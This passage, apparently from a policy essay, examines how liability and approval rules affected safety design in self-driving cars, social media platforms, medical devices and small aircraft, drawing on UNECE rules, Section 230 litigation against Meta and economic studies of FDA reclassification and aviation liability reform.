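The law thus determines part of the system's design. Engineers have to build a secure radio link and a way for the vehicle to propose manoeuvres, and the vehicle must put itself in a minimal risk condition if the link fails. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian during a similar attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, so a legal duty to stop safely does not ensure that engineers have thought of every way that stopping can go wrong.

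### From a formula to a safety case

Britain and Germany also use technical rules that governments negotiate at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane, dates from June 2020 and came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020). At first it covered speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads with a barrier between opposing lanes of traffic that ban pedestrians and cyclists.

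Parts of it are precise enough to calculate. If a slower car cuts in, and its sideways movement was visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever

*T* > *v*/12 + 0.35,

where *T* is the number of seconds until the cars would collide at their current speeds, and *v* is the difference between those speeds in metres per second. The formula assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the system must avoid the crash if *T* is above about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 metres.

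An engineer can design to that number, and a regulator can test a car against it on a track. But this works because following a lane on a motorway is a narrow task. Nobody has a comparable formula for driving a taxi across a city.

The UN forum approved much broader rules on 24 June 2026. They rely more on the manufacturer's management system, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their simulations are credible and install a data recorder. The rules do not cover systems that only assist a driver.

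Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the January draft as having general requirements for driving but no numerical thresholds. Under one requirement, a system facing an unavoidable collision "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's rule against hard braking in unavoidable crashes would have violated that requirement.

The general benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers explain how they define this driver, without presuming that any one approach is better. This flexibility is sensible for a changing technology, but a company could define a driver who is easy to match. Preventing that will depend largely on whether the approving officials know enough to object, which supports Schwartzstein and Shleifer's view that regulation is useful mainly because of regulators'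 expertise.

The June vote approved two legal instruments, one of which is a global technical regulation. Each country decides whether to write that regulation into its own law, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not. A safety case requires judgement, which fits badly with the objective tests that American standards need.

The other instrument, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. UN News reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which is too early for Regulation 185.

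### One crash under two legal systems

Suppose a driverless taxi mistakes a cyclist for part of a parked van and pulls across her path. Her injuries cost 400,000 in the local currency. She was riding without lights, so a court would consider her a quarter to blame.

In Britain, with the 2024 Act fully in force, the taxi's insurer would owe her 300,000. She would have to show that the taxi was driving itself and caused the accident, but not what was wrong with the software. In an American state that relies on general accident law, she would have to prove that a company was negligent or that the product was defective. Most states would also reduce her award for her share of the blame, but a few could award her nothing. In practice a company might settle quickly, as Uber did with the family in Tempe.

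| | Britain, with the 2024 Act fully in force | American state without a permit system |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist | The taxi's insurer | The company or its insurer, after a settlement or a successful suit |
| Who must disclose | The self-driving entity and the operator, when the rules or the minister require it | The company, in crash reports to NHTSA and in answer to the cyclist's lawyers |
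| Who looks for the cause | Inspectors who do not assign blame, and the minister when considering penalties | NHTSA when it suspects a defect, and the NTSB if it takes the case |
| Who must change the design | The self-driving entity, if the minister orders it | The manufacturer, through a recall for a safety defect |

The British system is clearly better for the cyclist, who gets paid without hiring a software expert. It is less clearly better at making engineers careful, because the insurer still has to prove a defect or negligence to recover its 300,000 from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore faces much the same uncertainty about what courts will require as an American manufacturer does. But the insurer has the money to pursue the claim and may have seen other crashes with the same cause.

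The bigger difference for design is that the British minister can act because a car broke a traffic rule, while NHTSA has to find a safety defect and would normally look for a pattern or an unreasonable risk.

Neither column describes London in December 2026, where software drives Uber and Wayve's cars while a licensed driver sits ready to intervene. Uber and Wayve, a British company, began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September. The cars have ordinary private hire licences, so the driver is legally responsible throughout the journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). If one hit the cyclist, she would probably have to show that the driver was careless, as with any minicab. For now, Britain holds the person in the seat responsible, much as Arizona did in 2018.

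### What Mercedes built

Drive Pilot, a Mercedes system that lets the driver look away in motorway traffic, is the clearest example of a design that fits an early rule. German authorities approved it under Regulation 157 in December 2021, and Mercedes began selling it in Germany the following May. It worked only on suitable motorways, in good conditions and at up to 60 km/h, the regulation's limit.

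Mercedes gave the car backup steering and brakes, a laser sensor, a detector for wet roads and microphones to pick up sirens. The regulation did not prescribe this equipment, but it required the car to stay in control after asking the driver to take over, normally for at least ten seconds. That would be hard to guarantee if a single fault could disable the steering. The car also had to check that the driver was available, using signs such as blinking or head movements.

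For years, Tesla's check on its drivers was much cruder than Mercedes's, but the comparison is not quite fair because Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road, while Mercedes told them they could stop. General Motors had also been stricter than Tesla, though no rule required it.

The speed limit is a better test of the law's effect. The UN raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023, but Mercedes kept its system in Germany at 60 km/h until 2025, and then raised it only to 95. It also offered the system in Nevada and California, where Regulation 157 does not apply, at up to 40 mph (about 64 km/h). The regulation probably explains the exact speed at launch. After January 2023, the company's caution or the limits of its technology must have mattered more.

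Mercedes has said that it takes responsibility for accidents the system causes when drivers use it correctly, which contrasts sharply with Tesla's position in court. In Germany, the promise probably adds little to existing legal liability, because the keeper's insurer pays the victim and the manufacturer is already liable for defects. It may have reassured customers more than it changed engineers' incentives.

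Approval documents could show whether engineers added a safeguard to satisfy the regulation or had already planned it. But under the UN rules, manufacturers keep the detailed safety analysis confidential and let only the authorities inspect it, so outsiders cannot check when a safeguard was planned.

British pilot schemes provide even less evidence. Before granting a permit for driverless passenger services, the authorities must consider whether the permit would help people learn how to serve older and disabled passengers. More than two years after Parliament passed this requirement, the London Assembly Transport Committee found that the vehicles on trial in London were not wheelchair accessible. The duty to consider accessibility evidently did not lead companies to build it into these vehicles.

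### Did early law slow deployment?

When Parliament passed the 2018 Act, the government aimed to have fully self-driving vehicles on the roads by 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead*. In May 2024 the Department for Transport said they could arrive by 2026. The robotaxi service that started in London in 2026 had drivers, while robotaxis were already available in many American cities, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

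Critics can reasonably blame the law for some of this. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), at first allowed a manufacturer to register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In Britain, a company needs a national permit and the consent of the local licensing authority to run a driverless taxi service. In London that authority is Transport for London, which had not published its criteria by October 2026. The London Assembly committee wants Transport for London to take over the permits altogether, so even jurisdiction is not entirely settled.

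Popa reports that by early September no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London, and says Wayve's cars have drivers because of the legal route rather than the technology. The second claim seems too strong. The permit scheme had been open for less than four months, and a company that was not ready to remove its drivers would also have chosen the older licence.

Much of the British delay came from incomplete legislation. The 2018 Act can hardly have caused it, because the Act only decided who pays after a crash. But for the next six years, Britain had no scheme for authorising the cars to which that rule would apply.

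There are also too few cars to show that caution made anyone safer. A London service with 100 driverless taxis, each covering 100 miles a day, would drive about 3.7 million miles a year. British roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle miles, so average human drivers covering the same distance would cause a death about once in 55 years. Even a service several times more dangerous than that would probably have no deaths in its first few years. Waymo's American results are based on far more driving, but the London Assembly committee was not convinced that they would apply to London's streets.

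Germany's experience makes it harder to attribute slow deployment to the law alone. Its 2021 statute has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas for more than five years. The first approval, in 2022, covered a parking garage at Stuttgart airport, where sensors in the building guide empty cars to their spaces. Companies may have found the German requirements too demanding or had nothing ready to deploy. Waymo, which had a working system, opened its first public driverless service around Phoenix, Arizona. The state's light rules may have attracted Waymo, but as an American company it might have started at home anyway. Knowing how many companies applied for German permits and gave up would help to separate these explanations.

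## Internet platforms: liability settled early as immunity

In February 1996, Congress left people liable for harmful posts they wrote on the internet but, with few exceptions, protected the companies that carried those posts. The large-scale deployment of social media can reasonably be dated to August 2008, when Facebook passed 100 million users, about 12 years after the liability rule. But Congress set no safety standard for platforms, required no permit and created no regulator to check them. If settling liability early were enough to improve safety engineering, it should have done so for social media.

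### What Congress settled

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act was partly a response to a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an online service that screened its message boards. A New York judge held that this screening made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, so it could be liable for a defamatory post it had missed. CompuServe, a rival that did not review posts, had escaped liability in 1991, so the safest policy for a company was not to review posts.

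Congress removed that penalty. The US Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* (2017) bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Congress wanted to keep the internet largely unregulated and to encourage filters that parents could use. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

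The immunity does not depend on whether a company moderates, as Kenneth Zeran learned when he sued America Online (AOL). In April 1995, somebody advertised T-shirts on AOL that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Zeran's phone number. He had nothing to do with the shirts, but was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that AOL had removed the posts too slowly, and that it was at least like a bookshop, which can be liable once it knows that a book is defamatory.

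In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that AOL was immune even if it had been told about the posts, so a company that ignored complaints had the same immunity as one that acted on them quickly. The judges feared that liability would chill speech because no service could screen millions of messages, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and many other courts followed the ruling, the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* notes. A critique in FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that Congress wrote the law to encourage screening, not to promote speech in general.

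### Safety work without a mandate

Platforms moderated anyway, because users and advertisers tend to leave a site full of threats and pornography. In May 2017, after people had broadcast killings and suicides live, Facebook said it would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it already had. In February 2019, a video blogger showed that paedophiles were gathering in the comments under ordinary YouTube videos of children. Large advertisers suspended their spending, and within two weeks YouTube had switched off comments on most videos featuring children.

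That was faster than most car recalls, but it depended on publicity and on managers who cared about it. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company cut its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55, according to figures it gave Australia's online safety regulator. A company can cut a voluntary moderation team whenever it wants, just as DJI could remove its geofencing.

Federal law does require a platform to report child sexual abuse images that it knows about, though not to search for them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sends many such reports without anyone looking at the files first. Police in New Mexico then need a warrant to open the files. The commander of the state's unit testified that this applied to about 75 per cent of Meta's reports there, and that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". The duty to report came with no standard for making the reports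 useful.

### What Meta's own research found

That testimony comes from a suit that New Mexico filed against Meta in December 2023. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes several internal documents:

| Date | What Meta's staff wrote |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" |
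| June 2019 | Of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", 26% were teenagers |
| May 2020 | Fewer notifications meant fewer sessions and less time spent |
| October 2020 | The "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of adult–minor connections that broke the rules |
| August 2022 | 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use |
| June 2023 | Teenagers had worse experiences than adults, and engagement especially drove what they saw |

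The state used these documents to win a case, and internal slides are weaker evidence than a controlled study. They do show that Meta's staff were finding hazards, which is the first step in safety engineering, but designing against those hazards took longer. In March 2021, 21 months after the 2019 tests, Instagram began to stop adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them. In August 2026 the judge still thought it necessary to order Meta never to recommend a minor's account to an adult stranger.

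The notifications slide suggests one reason for the delay. Meta makes money by showing ads to its users, so a safeguard that reduces the time they spend on its platforms costs it money. Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, said that Meta could give safety and long-run value more weight in its recommendations, but commonly relied on very short experiments. It is easy to measure lost user time in a short experiment, but probably not how much depression a safeguard prevents.

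Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a federal court that internal studies had found much more harm to young users than Meta acknowledged publicly, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The maker of a syringe pump would have to show its hazard analysis to a regulator, but nobody outside Meta had a similar right to see those studies. Meta did publish reports on how much harmful content its users encountered, but another expert testified that these measured what Meta's own systems could detect.

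### From posts to product design

Plaintiffs eventually got around the immunity by suing over a product's design instead of users' posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash argued that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed, combined with the app's unexplained rewards, encouraged dangerous driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from a claim over its own design. Snap removed the filter the next month, saying that hardly anyone used it.

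In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court allowed claims over the death of a ten-year-old who had tried a "Blackout Challenge" that the app recommended. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression. This theory is broader than the one in *Lemmon*, because almost every large platform recommends content.

Three cases reached trial in 2026:

| Case | Result | Later steps |
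|---|---|---|
| A 20-year-old woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | In March, a jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million, plus $3 million in punitive damages | The judge denied a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July |
| New Mexico against Meta | In March, a jury found 75,000 consumer law violations, at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million; in August, the judge added $567 million for a public nuisance | Meta said it would appeal both |
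| States against Meta, federal court in California | In August, Meta settled during the trial's second week for up to $17.1 billion over ten years | The judge approved the settlement |

ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled the Los Angeles case before trial, and that the verdict could influence thousands of similar suits. Meta plans to appeal in New Mexico, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a judge approved Meta's settlement, which covers 29 states.

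Meta's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion. Even the full settlement comes to roughly three days of revenue a year, so its design requirements may matter more than the money.

The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to stop most notifications to minors at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts from them by default, and limit them to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. The limit works out to about three hours a day, so it would restrict only heavy users. The order also covers romantic conversations between minors and Meta's AI chatbots. It has no deadline and applies only in New Mexico (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

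The judge did not restrict autoplay, infinite scrolling or recommendation algorithms, although he found that they contributed to compulsive use. These features determine how other people's posts appear, so he thought an order restricting them could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Section 230 had not stopped the suit, but it still limited the changes he was willing to order.

He was also reluctant to restrict Meta alone when its rivals use the same features. The states' settlement directly addresses the problem that a firm can lose ground to competitors by adding a safeguard they lack. About 30 per cent of the money is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt the same age checks and match the payment, according to San Jose Inside's *Meta Agrees To Pay Nearly $17B in Settlement with States*. The settlement's limits on daily and night-time use could also become stricter if competitors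 adopt similar ones, CyberInsider reports.

The harm done by any one feature is less certain. An expert for New Mexico estimated that 21 per cent of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health problem would not have had one without social media. The estimate adjusts for other differences between children, but it relies on survey data from a single year, so it is hard to tell whether social media made children unhappy or unhappy children used it more. Meta's experts said research had not established a causal link. The judge found the state's evidence more convincing, but an engineer could not tell from the estimate which feature to fix first. Sonia Livingstone, a researcher quoted by Huamani and Schuettler, expects the evidence for each feature alone to be weaker than the evidence for the combination.

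### An early law that got in the way

Almost all of these safeguards require a platform to know who is a child. Congress legislated early on this too. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 bars companies from knowingly collecting personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. This is why so many platforms set their minimum age at 13.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that the Act now hinders age checks. The judge concluded that he could not order Meta to request children's data, even to find out whether they were too young to use its platforms. Meta also could not freely use such data to train software that estimates age. The word "knowingly" may have discouraged age checks further, since a company that did not know a user's age faced less legal risk.

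The 1998 Act is a good example of a mistaken early rule. Congress sensibly protected children's privacy, but did not foresee that platforms would later need some of the protected data to keep children away from strangers.

### Changes that followed a law or a lawsuit

European lawmakers have since regulated platform design directly. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and harm to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess their risks every year and pay for an independent audit. Fines under the Act can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The assessments resemble safety cases, though platforms do not generally need approval before launch.

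| Design change | Likely cause | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Snap removes its speed filter, June 2021 | *Lemmon v. Snap* | Strong on timing, but Snap had little to lose |
| Instagram makes new accounts for under-16s private by default, July 2021 | Britain's children's design code, which companies had to follow from September 2021 | Plausible, but the press and Congress were also pressing Meta |
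| Meta offers Europeans feeds that do not use their personal data for ranking, August 2023 | Digital Services Act | Strong: the Act required the option |
| TikTok withdraws an app feature that rewards people for watching videos, 2024 | Digital Services Act | Strong: the European Commission had threatened to suspend it |
| Instagram introduces restricted accounts for teenagers, September 2024 | American suits, proposed American laws, British law | Impossible to separate |
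| Reddit and other sites check ages in Britain, July 2025 | Online Safety Act | Strong: the duty began that month |
| Meta agrees to limits on teenagers' daily use in America, August 2026 | The states' suit | Direct |

A company that changes a product only in the places where a law applies probably did so because of the law. The settlement gives young Americans the option of a "non-personalized feed", according to Michigan Public (2026). Meta had offered Europeans something similar for three years, so it already had the technology to offer one in the United States.

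The TikTok case comes closest to a change in the engineering process. In April 2024, TikTok launched the rewards in France and Spain without first giving the Commission a risk assessment, which the Act requires for features likely to have a serious effect. It suspended them within days of the Commission's threat, and later promised not to bring them back in the EU. The rule let officials act before most Europeans could use the feature, but it did not make TikTok examine the hazard before launch.

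### The case for immunity

Liability for users' posts could have suppressed a great deal of lawful speech. Suppose a post that draws a complaint has a 10 per cent chance of being unlawful, and the platform would owe 1,000 for leaving an unlawful post up. Ignoring the complaint costs the platform 100 on average, and having a lawyer check the post costs 30. Deleting it costs perhaps a cent in lost advertising, so the platform will delete it unread, and nine in ten such deletions will remove something lawful. Henry and colleagues would be wary of full liability here because the post mostly benefits people other than the platform.

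Small companies would probably suffer most, because they cannot spread the cost of lawyers over billions of users. Several volunteer-run forums, including one for hamster owners, announced that they would close before Britain's first duties took effect in March 2025.

These arguments are much stronger for posts than for product design. Reason's *A jury hit Meta with a $375 million verdict* (2026) disputes this distinction, arguing that no design complaint matters without the content. The objection is fair for suits over recommendations, since an endless feed hooks users only if they want to see what is in it. It is less persuasive for a notification sent at two in the morning, and it hardly applies to Snapchat's speed filter, which showed the user's own speed. Congress could have protected platforms from suits over posts while leaving them liable for features like these.

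### Would liability have changed the design?

Section 230 helped with the task Congress had in mind by letting companies hire moderators without the risk Prodigy had faced, and they hired thousands. But it gave them no legal reason to make the product itself safer. In terms of the earlier retrofit example, companies could assume the chance of having to add a safeguard later was close to zero, so they had little reason to include it in the first design.

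But replacing immunity with ordinary liability might not have fixed this. Since 2000, EU law has protected a company hosting illegal content only if it doesn't know about the content or removes it promptly once it does. This is close to the rule Zeran wanted. Europeans nevertheless got the same feeds and notifications as Americans. Liability for known posts gives a company a reason to remove those posts but not to redesign its feed. The comparison is imperfect because most of the big platforms were American and may have designed mainly for their home market.

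Meta's own products also differ in hazard under the same immunity. The judge found that WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, was not a cause of the nuisance because it does not recommend strangers or their posts to children. WhatsApp began as a paid messaging service, while Instagram grew by connecting people and holding their attention. The difference in hazard came from each product's purpose, which no law had required Meta to examine.

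The lawsuits may also discourage companies from doing the kind of research that exposed the problem. Meta's internal studies became the plaintiffs' best evidence, and a company that had never studied its teenage users would have had fewer damaging documents. Figueroa and colleagues predicted this kind of disincentive. The settlement partly addresses it by creating an independent research foundation, which Meta will supply with data from users who consent. In New Mexico, the judge ordered Meta to keep its research data available and let universities, rather than Meta, decide who may use it.

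## Measured effects when liability or approval rules changed

Economists have studied rule changes that applied to some products but not to similar ones. These studies come closer to isolating the law's effect than comparisons between sectors do.

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose inventors filed 8 patents a year on one type of medical device before regulators relaxed its rules, and 25 a year afterwards. If patents on similar devices under unchanged rules rose from 8 to 13 over the same period, an economist would subtract that rise of 5 from the rise of 17 and attribute the remaining 12 to the new rule. This estimate is right only if patents in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rule.

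### Lighter approval for familiar devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, Class II devices usually need only premarket notification, and most makers of Class I devices only register their factories. In a survey of mostly young companies, FDA-related costs averaged about $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

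Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved medical devices to a less strictly regulated class. The FDA moved 12 types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses and digital mammography machines. In 1996 and 1998 it also moved many types from Class II to Class I, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Rogers excluded moves from Class III that manufacturers had requested, because a company may ask for lighter rules when it already has a product ready. The long-run rise in patents was more than twice as large after the requested moves.

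The main comparison was with the most similar device types that the FDA never reclassified:

| Yearly figure per device type | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: estimated change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (could be chance) |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
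| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (borderline) | 0.21 | −0.4 (borderline) |

Leaving Class III had the larger effect on innovation. Companies also submitted about four times as many new devices to the FDA. Firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, and those with the most by about 50 per cent. Patents grew especially fast in areas such as catheters and coatings, so engineers seem to have been improving products as well as copying them.

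Prices of medical procedures hardly changed after devices left Class III, but they fell by about 27 per cent after devices left Class II. (Rogers gives 32 per cent, which treats a change of 0.32 in the logarithm as a percentage.)

Rogers concludes that severe events did not increase when devices left Class III, because the estimates vary between comparison groups and most could be due to chance. This conclusion gives too little weight to the hospitalisation figure. In the preferred comparison, each device type had about three more reported hospitalisations a year, a rise that chance alone would rarely produce. Wider use may explain some of it, since doctors who use more devices will report more injuries even if each device is as safe as before. Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to data on how often doctors used them, too few to correct for this.

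### Did liability replace approval?

The fall in injuries after devices moved from Class II to Class I is more surprising. Rogers attributes it to the greater liability that came with less regulation. In the early 1990s, courts often held that FDA clearance of a Class II device blocked state liability suits. Makers whose devices moved to Class I could no longer use clearance as a defence, so they had more reason to prevent injuries.

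Safety improved more at large firms than at small ones, which fits Shavell's argument that firms take less care when they cannot pay for the harm they cause.

The other finding comes from 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I. Most of their makers could already be sued by then, so the change removed the review without adding liability. Neither serious events nor recalls changed significantly. Together, the two episodes separate the effects of approval and liability better than any of the sector comparisons. They suggest that dropping the review did little harm by itself and that added liability produced the earlier improvement.

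The timing fits this account less well. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in general, so devices that stayed in Class II lost much of it around the time of the first move and before the second. If liability was making devices safer, those devices should have improved too, narrowing the gap that Rogers measured.

Rogers also found some evidence of what engineers did by searching patents for words such as "hazard" and "failsafe". Before the move to Class I, a device type had a 4.6 per cent chance of having at least one such patent in a given year. After the move, that chance rose by about 4 percentage points. One patent described adding alarms for excess pressure to medical gas gauges. Another described a table for scanning newborns, with a safety barrier and automatic checks for magnetic objects.

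But a type with more patents is more likely to have at least one that mentions safety. By a rough calculation, the estimated growth in patents would have raised that chance to about 7.4 per cent even if inventors had paid no extra attention to safety.

Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, commented on an earlier version of the study and questioned whether injuries had fallen at all. The table shows that each deregulated type had only 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year before the move, so the count could not have fallen by the estimated 1.8. Nearly all of the estimated fall must therefore come from a rise in reports about the comparison devices.

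Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, points out that the FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, the year of the first big move to Class I. If the comparison devices had always caused more injuries that nobody recorded, the new reports would make the deregulated devices look safer even if actual injury rates had not changed. Matching devices on their earlier counts does little to prevent this error when nearly all those counts were close to zero.

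Rogers has since tried to answer this. Serious events also fell in reports from people other than manufacturers, and they fell per procedure for the 15 device types with suitable data. Recalls dropped too, by about half from the seventh year onwards. These checks help, but the recall data begin in 2000, after both moves, so nobody can compare recalls before and after. The safest conclusion is that lighter review did not visibly increase harm among these low-risk devices, while the evidence that it reduced harm is weaker.

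### Old devices and new ones

Rogers also found that lighter rules worked better for older technologies. For each device type, Rogers estimated how the share of reports that were serious changed after the move, and compared this with how long the type had existed. Types leaving Class III became safer on this measure if they were more than about 30 years old. The threshold for types leaving Class II was about 63 years, so a type deregulated in 1996 would have to date from about 1933 or earlier.

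This is probably because, after decades of use, engineers know how a device fails and have written standards to prevent it. A regulator's review then adds little. Testing a newer device before sale may still reveal unknown faults.

The exact ages deserve little weight. Few device types left Class III, and for types leaving Class II, the link with age was no longer statistically significant when Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share. The FDA also chose which devices to move, and one of its criteria in 1998 was that a type had no reported deaths in previous years. Fiedler doubts that the Class III results apply to many other Class III devices, because the ones the FDA moved were so different from the rest.

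By one estimate, over 80 per cent of Class III device types are already past the 30-year mark, and Rogers treats them as a large pool of candidates for lighter rules. But the FDA may have kept some of them in Class III because their failure can still kill the user, as when a pacemaker stops.

### Aircraft makers and aircraft owners

Liability can lead a medical device maker to change the design and a doctor to use the device differently. Researchers can study the user's response alone by looking at an American law on small aircraft.

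Makers of small planes once faced lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades earlier. Cessna had been making small planes since 1927, and the average plane in the American fleet was more than 24 years old. Cessna and a rival, Beech, stopped making small planes because of liability. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended makers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. A newly installed part started its own 18-year period.

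The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 generally barred owners from suing a plane's maker over a crash once the plane was 18 years old. Because a plane's design did not change at that age, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes over and under 18, before and after the Act. They drew a sample of 20,000 planes from federal records covering 1982 to 2003.

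An earlier version of the study found that the Act cut a plane's chance of an accident in a given year by about 11 per cent, from 0.74 per cent to 0.66 per cent. The published version put the reduction at 13.6 per cent, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

Several checks in the 2008 version support the result. Accidents fell by about 12 per cent among planes that turned 18 in the years after the Act. When Helland and Tabarrok ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987, they found no reduction. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a reduction of about 15 per cent, though this could be due to chance.

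The proposed explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the harm. Once owners could no longer sue a plane's maker, they had more reason to avoid accidents. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5 per cent, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds.

Pilots' other precautions were harder to measure because the only records came from accidents, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, since weather should affect careful and careless pilots more equally. In those accidents, pilots of planes whose makers were not liable were more likely to be wearing seat belts, to have filed a flight plan and to have had the plane inspected in the past year.

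The main problem is that some of the reduction in accidents came from people flying less, which is safer but also means they lost the use of their planes. The change in accidents per hour flown is much less obvious.

Helland and Tabarrok calculated that an 11 per cent reduction in accidents would mean about 58 fewer deaths a year. That estimate is hard to defend, because when they separated accidents by severity, only minor ones had fallen. Those fell by nearly 100 per cent, which they admit is too much to believe. It would make sense for the loss of the right to sue to affect mainly smaller risks, since pilots already have the best possible reason to avoid a fatal crash.

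The result also doesn't show whether liability makes engineers design safer planes, because the design was fixed. Makers remained liable for the first 18 years of a new plane's life. Owners can respond only if they have some control over the risk. Unlike a pilot, who can have an engine inspected, a patient cannot inspect an implant.

Liability can also affect safety by keeping new designs off the market. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that plane makers' liability costs rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, which they blame for a 90 per cent fall in sales of new planes. Owners kept flying old ones, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often.

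This evidence is weaker than the comparison at age 18 because recession and high interest rates also discouraged buyers in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain all the lost sales. But Cessna and Beech resumed making small planes soon after the Act. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model predicts that producers will return in this way when lawmakers reduce the threat of liability.

### When liability stops a product and when it improves one

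Around 1990, many patients sued over jaw implants that had broken down inside them. The maker, Vitek, went bankrupt, so they sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won most of these cases but spent far more defending them than it had earned from the material. DuPont and other large suppliers then restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied the effect of this surge in suppliers' risk. They found that innovation in implants fell sharply compared with other medical technologies, but patenting on the polymers themselves did not change significantly. Chemical companies sold very little to implant makers, so the cheapest way to avoid being sued was to stop selling to them. Engineers who wanted to design a better implant then had trouble buying the materials.

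Suppliers of implant materials had learned how expensive liability could be under rules that had not changed, as a firm might after a surprising verdict on a new technology. In 1998, Congress passed a law that protects most of these suppliers from liability suits.

Other events could account for part of the fall. In 1992 the FDA restricted silicone breast implants, and patients may have lost trust in implants in general. Galasso and Luo measured innovation, not injuries. If some of the implants that were never developed would have failed like Vitek's, patients were better off without those.

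In late 2009, the American press reported that CT scanners had given patients far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents and FDA clearances for radiation devices with those for other devices. After the reports, makers of radiation devices developed more technologies that reduced the risk and brought out more new products.

This followed a change in how dangerous people thought CT scanners were, so it would be a mistake to credit liability law. Hospitals wanted safer machines, which makers could sell. Regulators had also become more cautious. The FDA began taking much longer to approve radiation devices than other devices (Galasso and Luo 2020, *Online Appendices*), and California passed a law in 2010 that made hospitals record the dose from each CT scan. Engineers may have been responding to officials as well as to customers.

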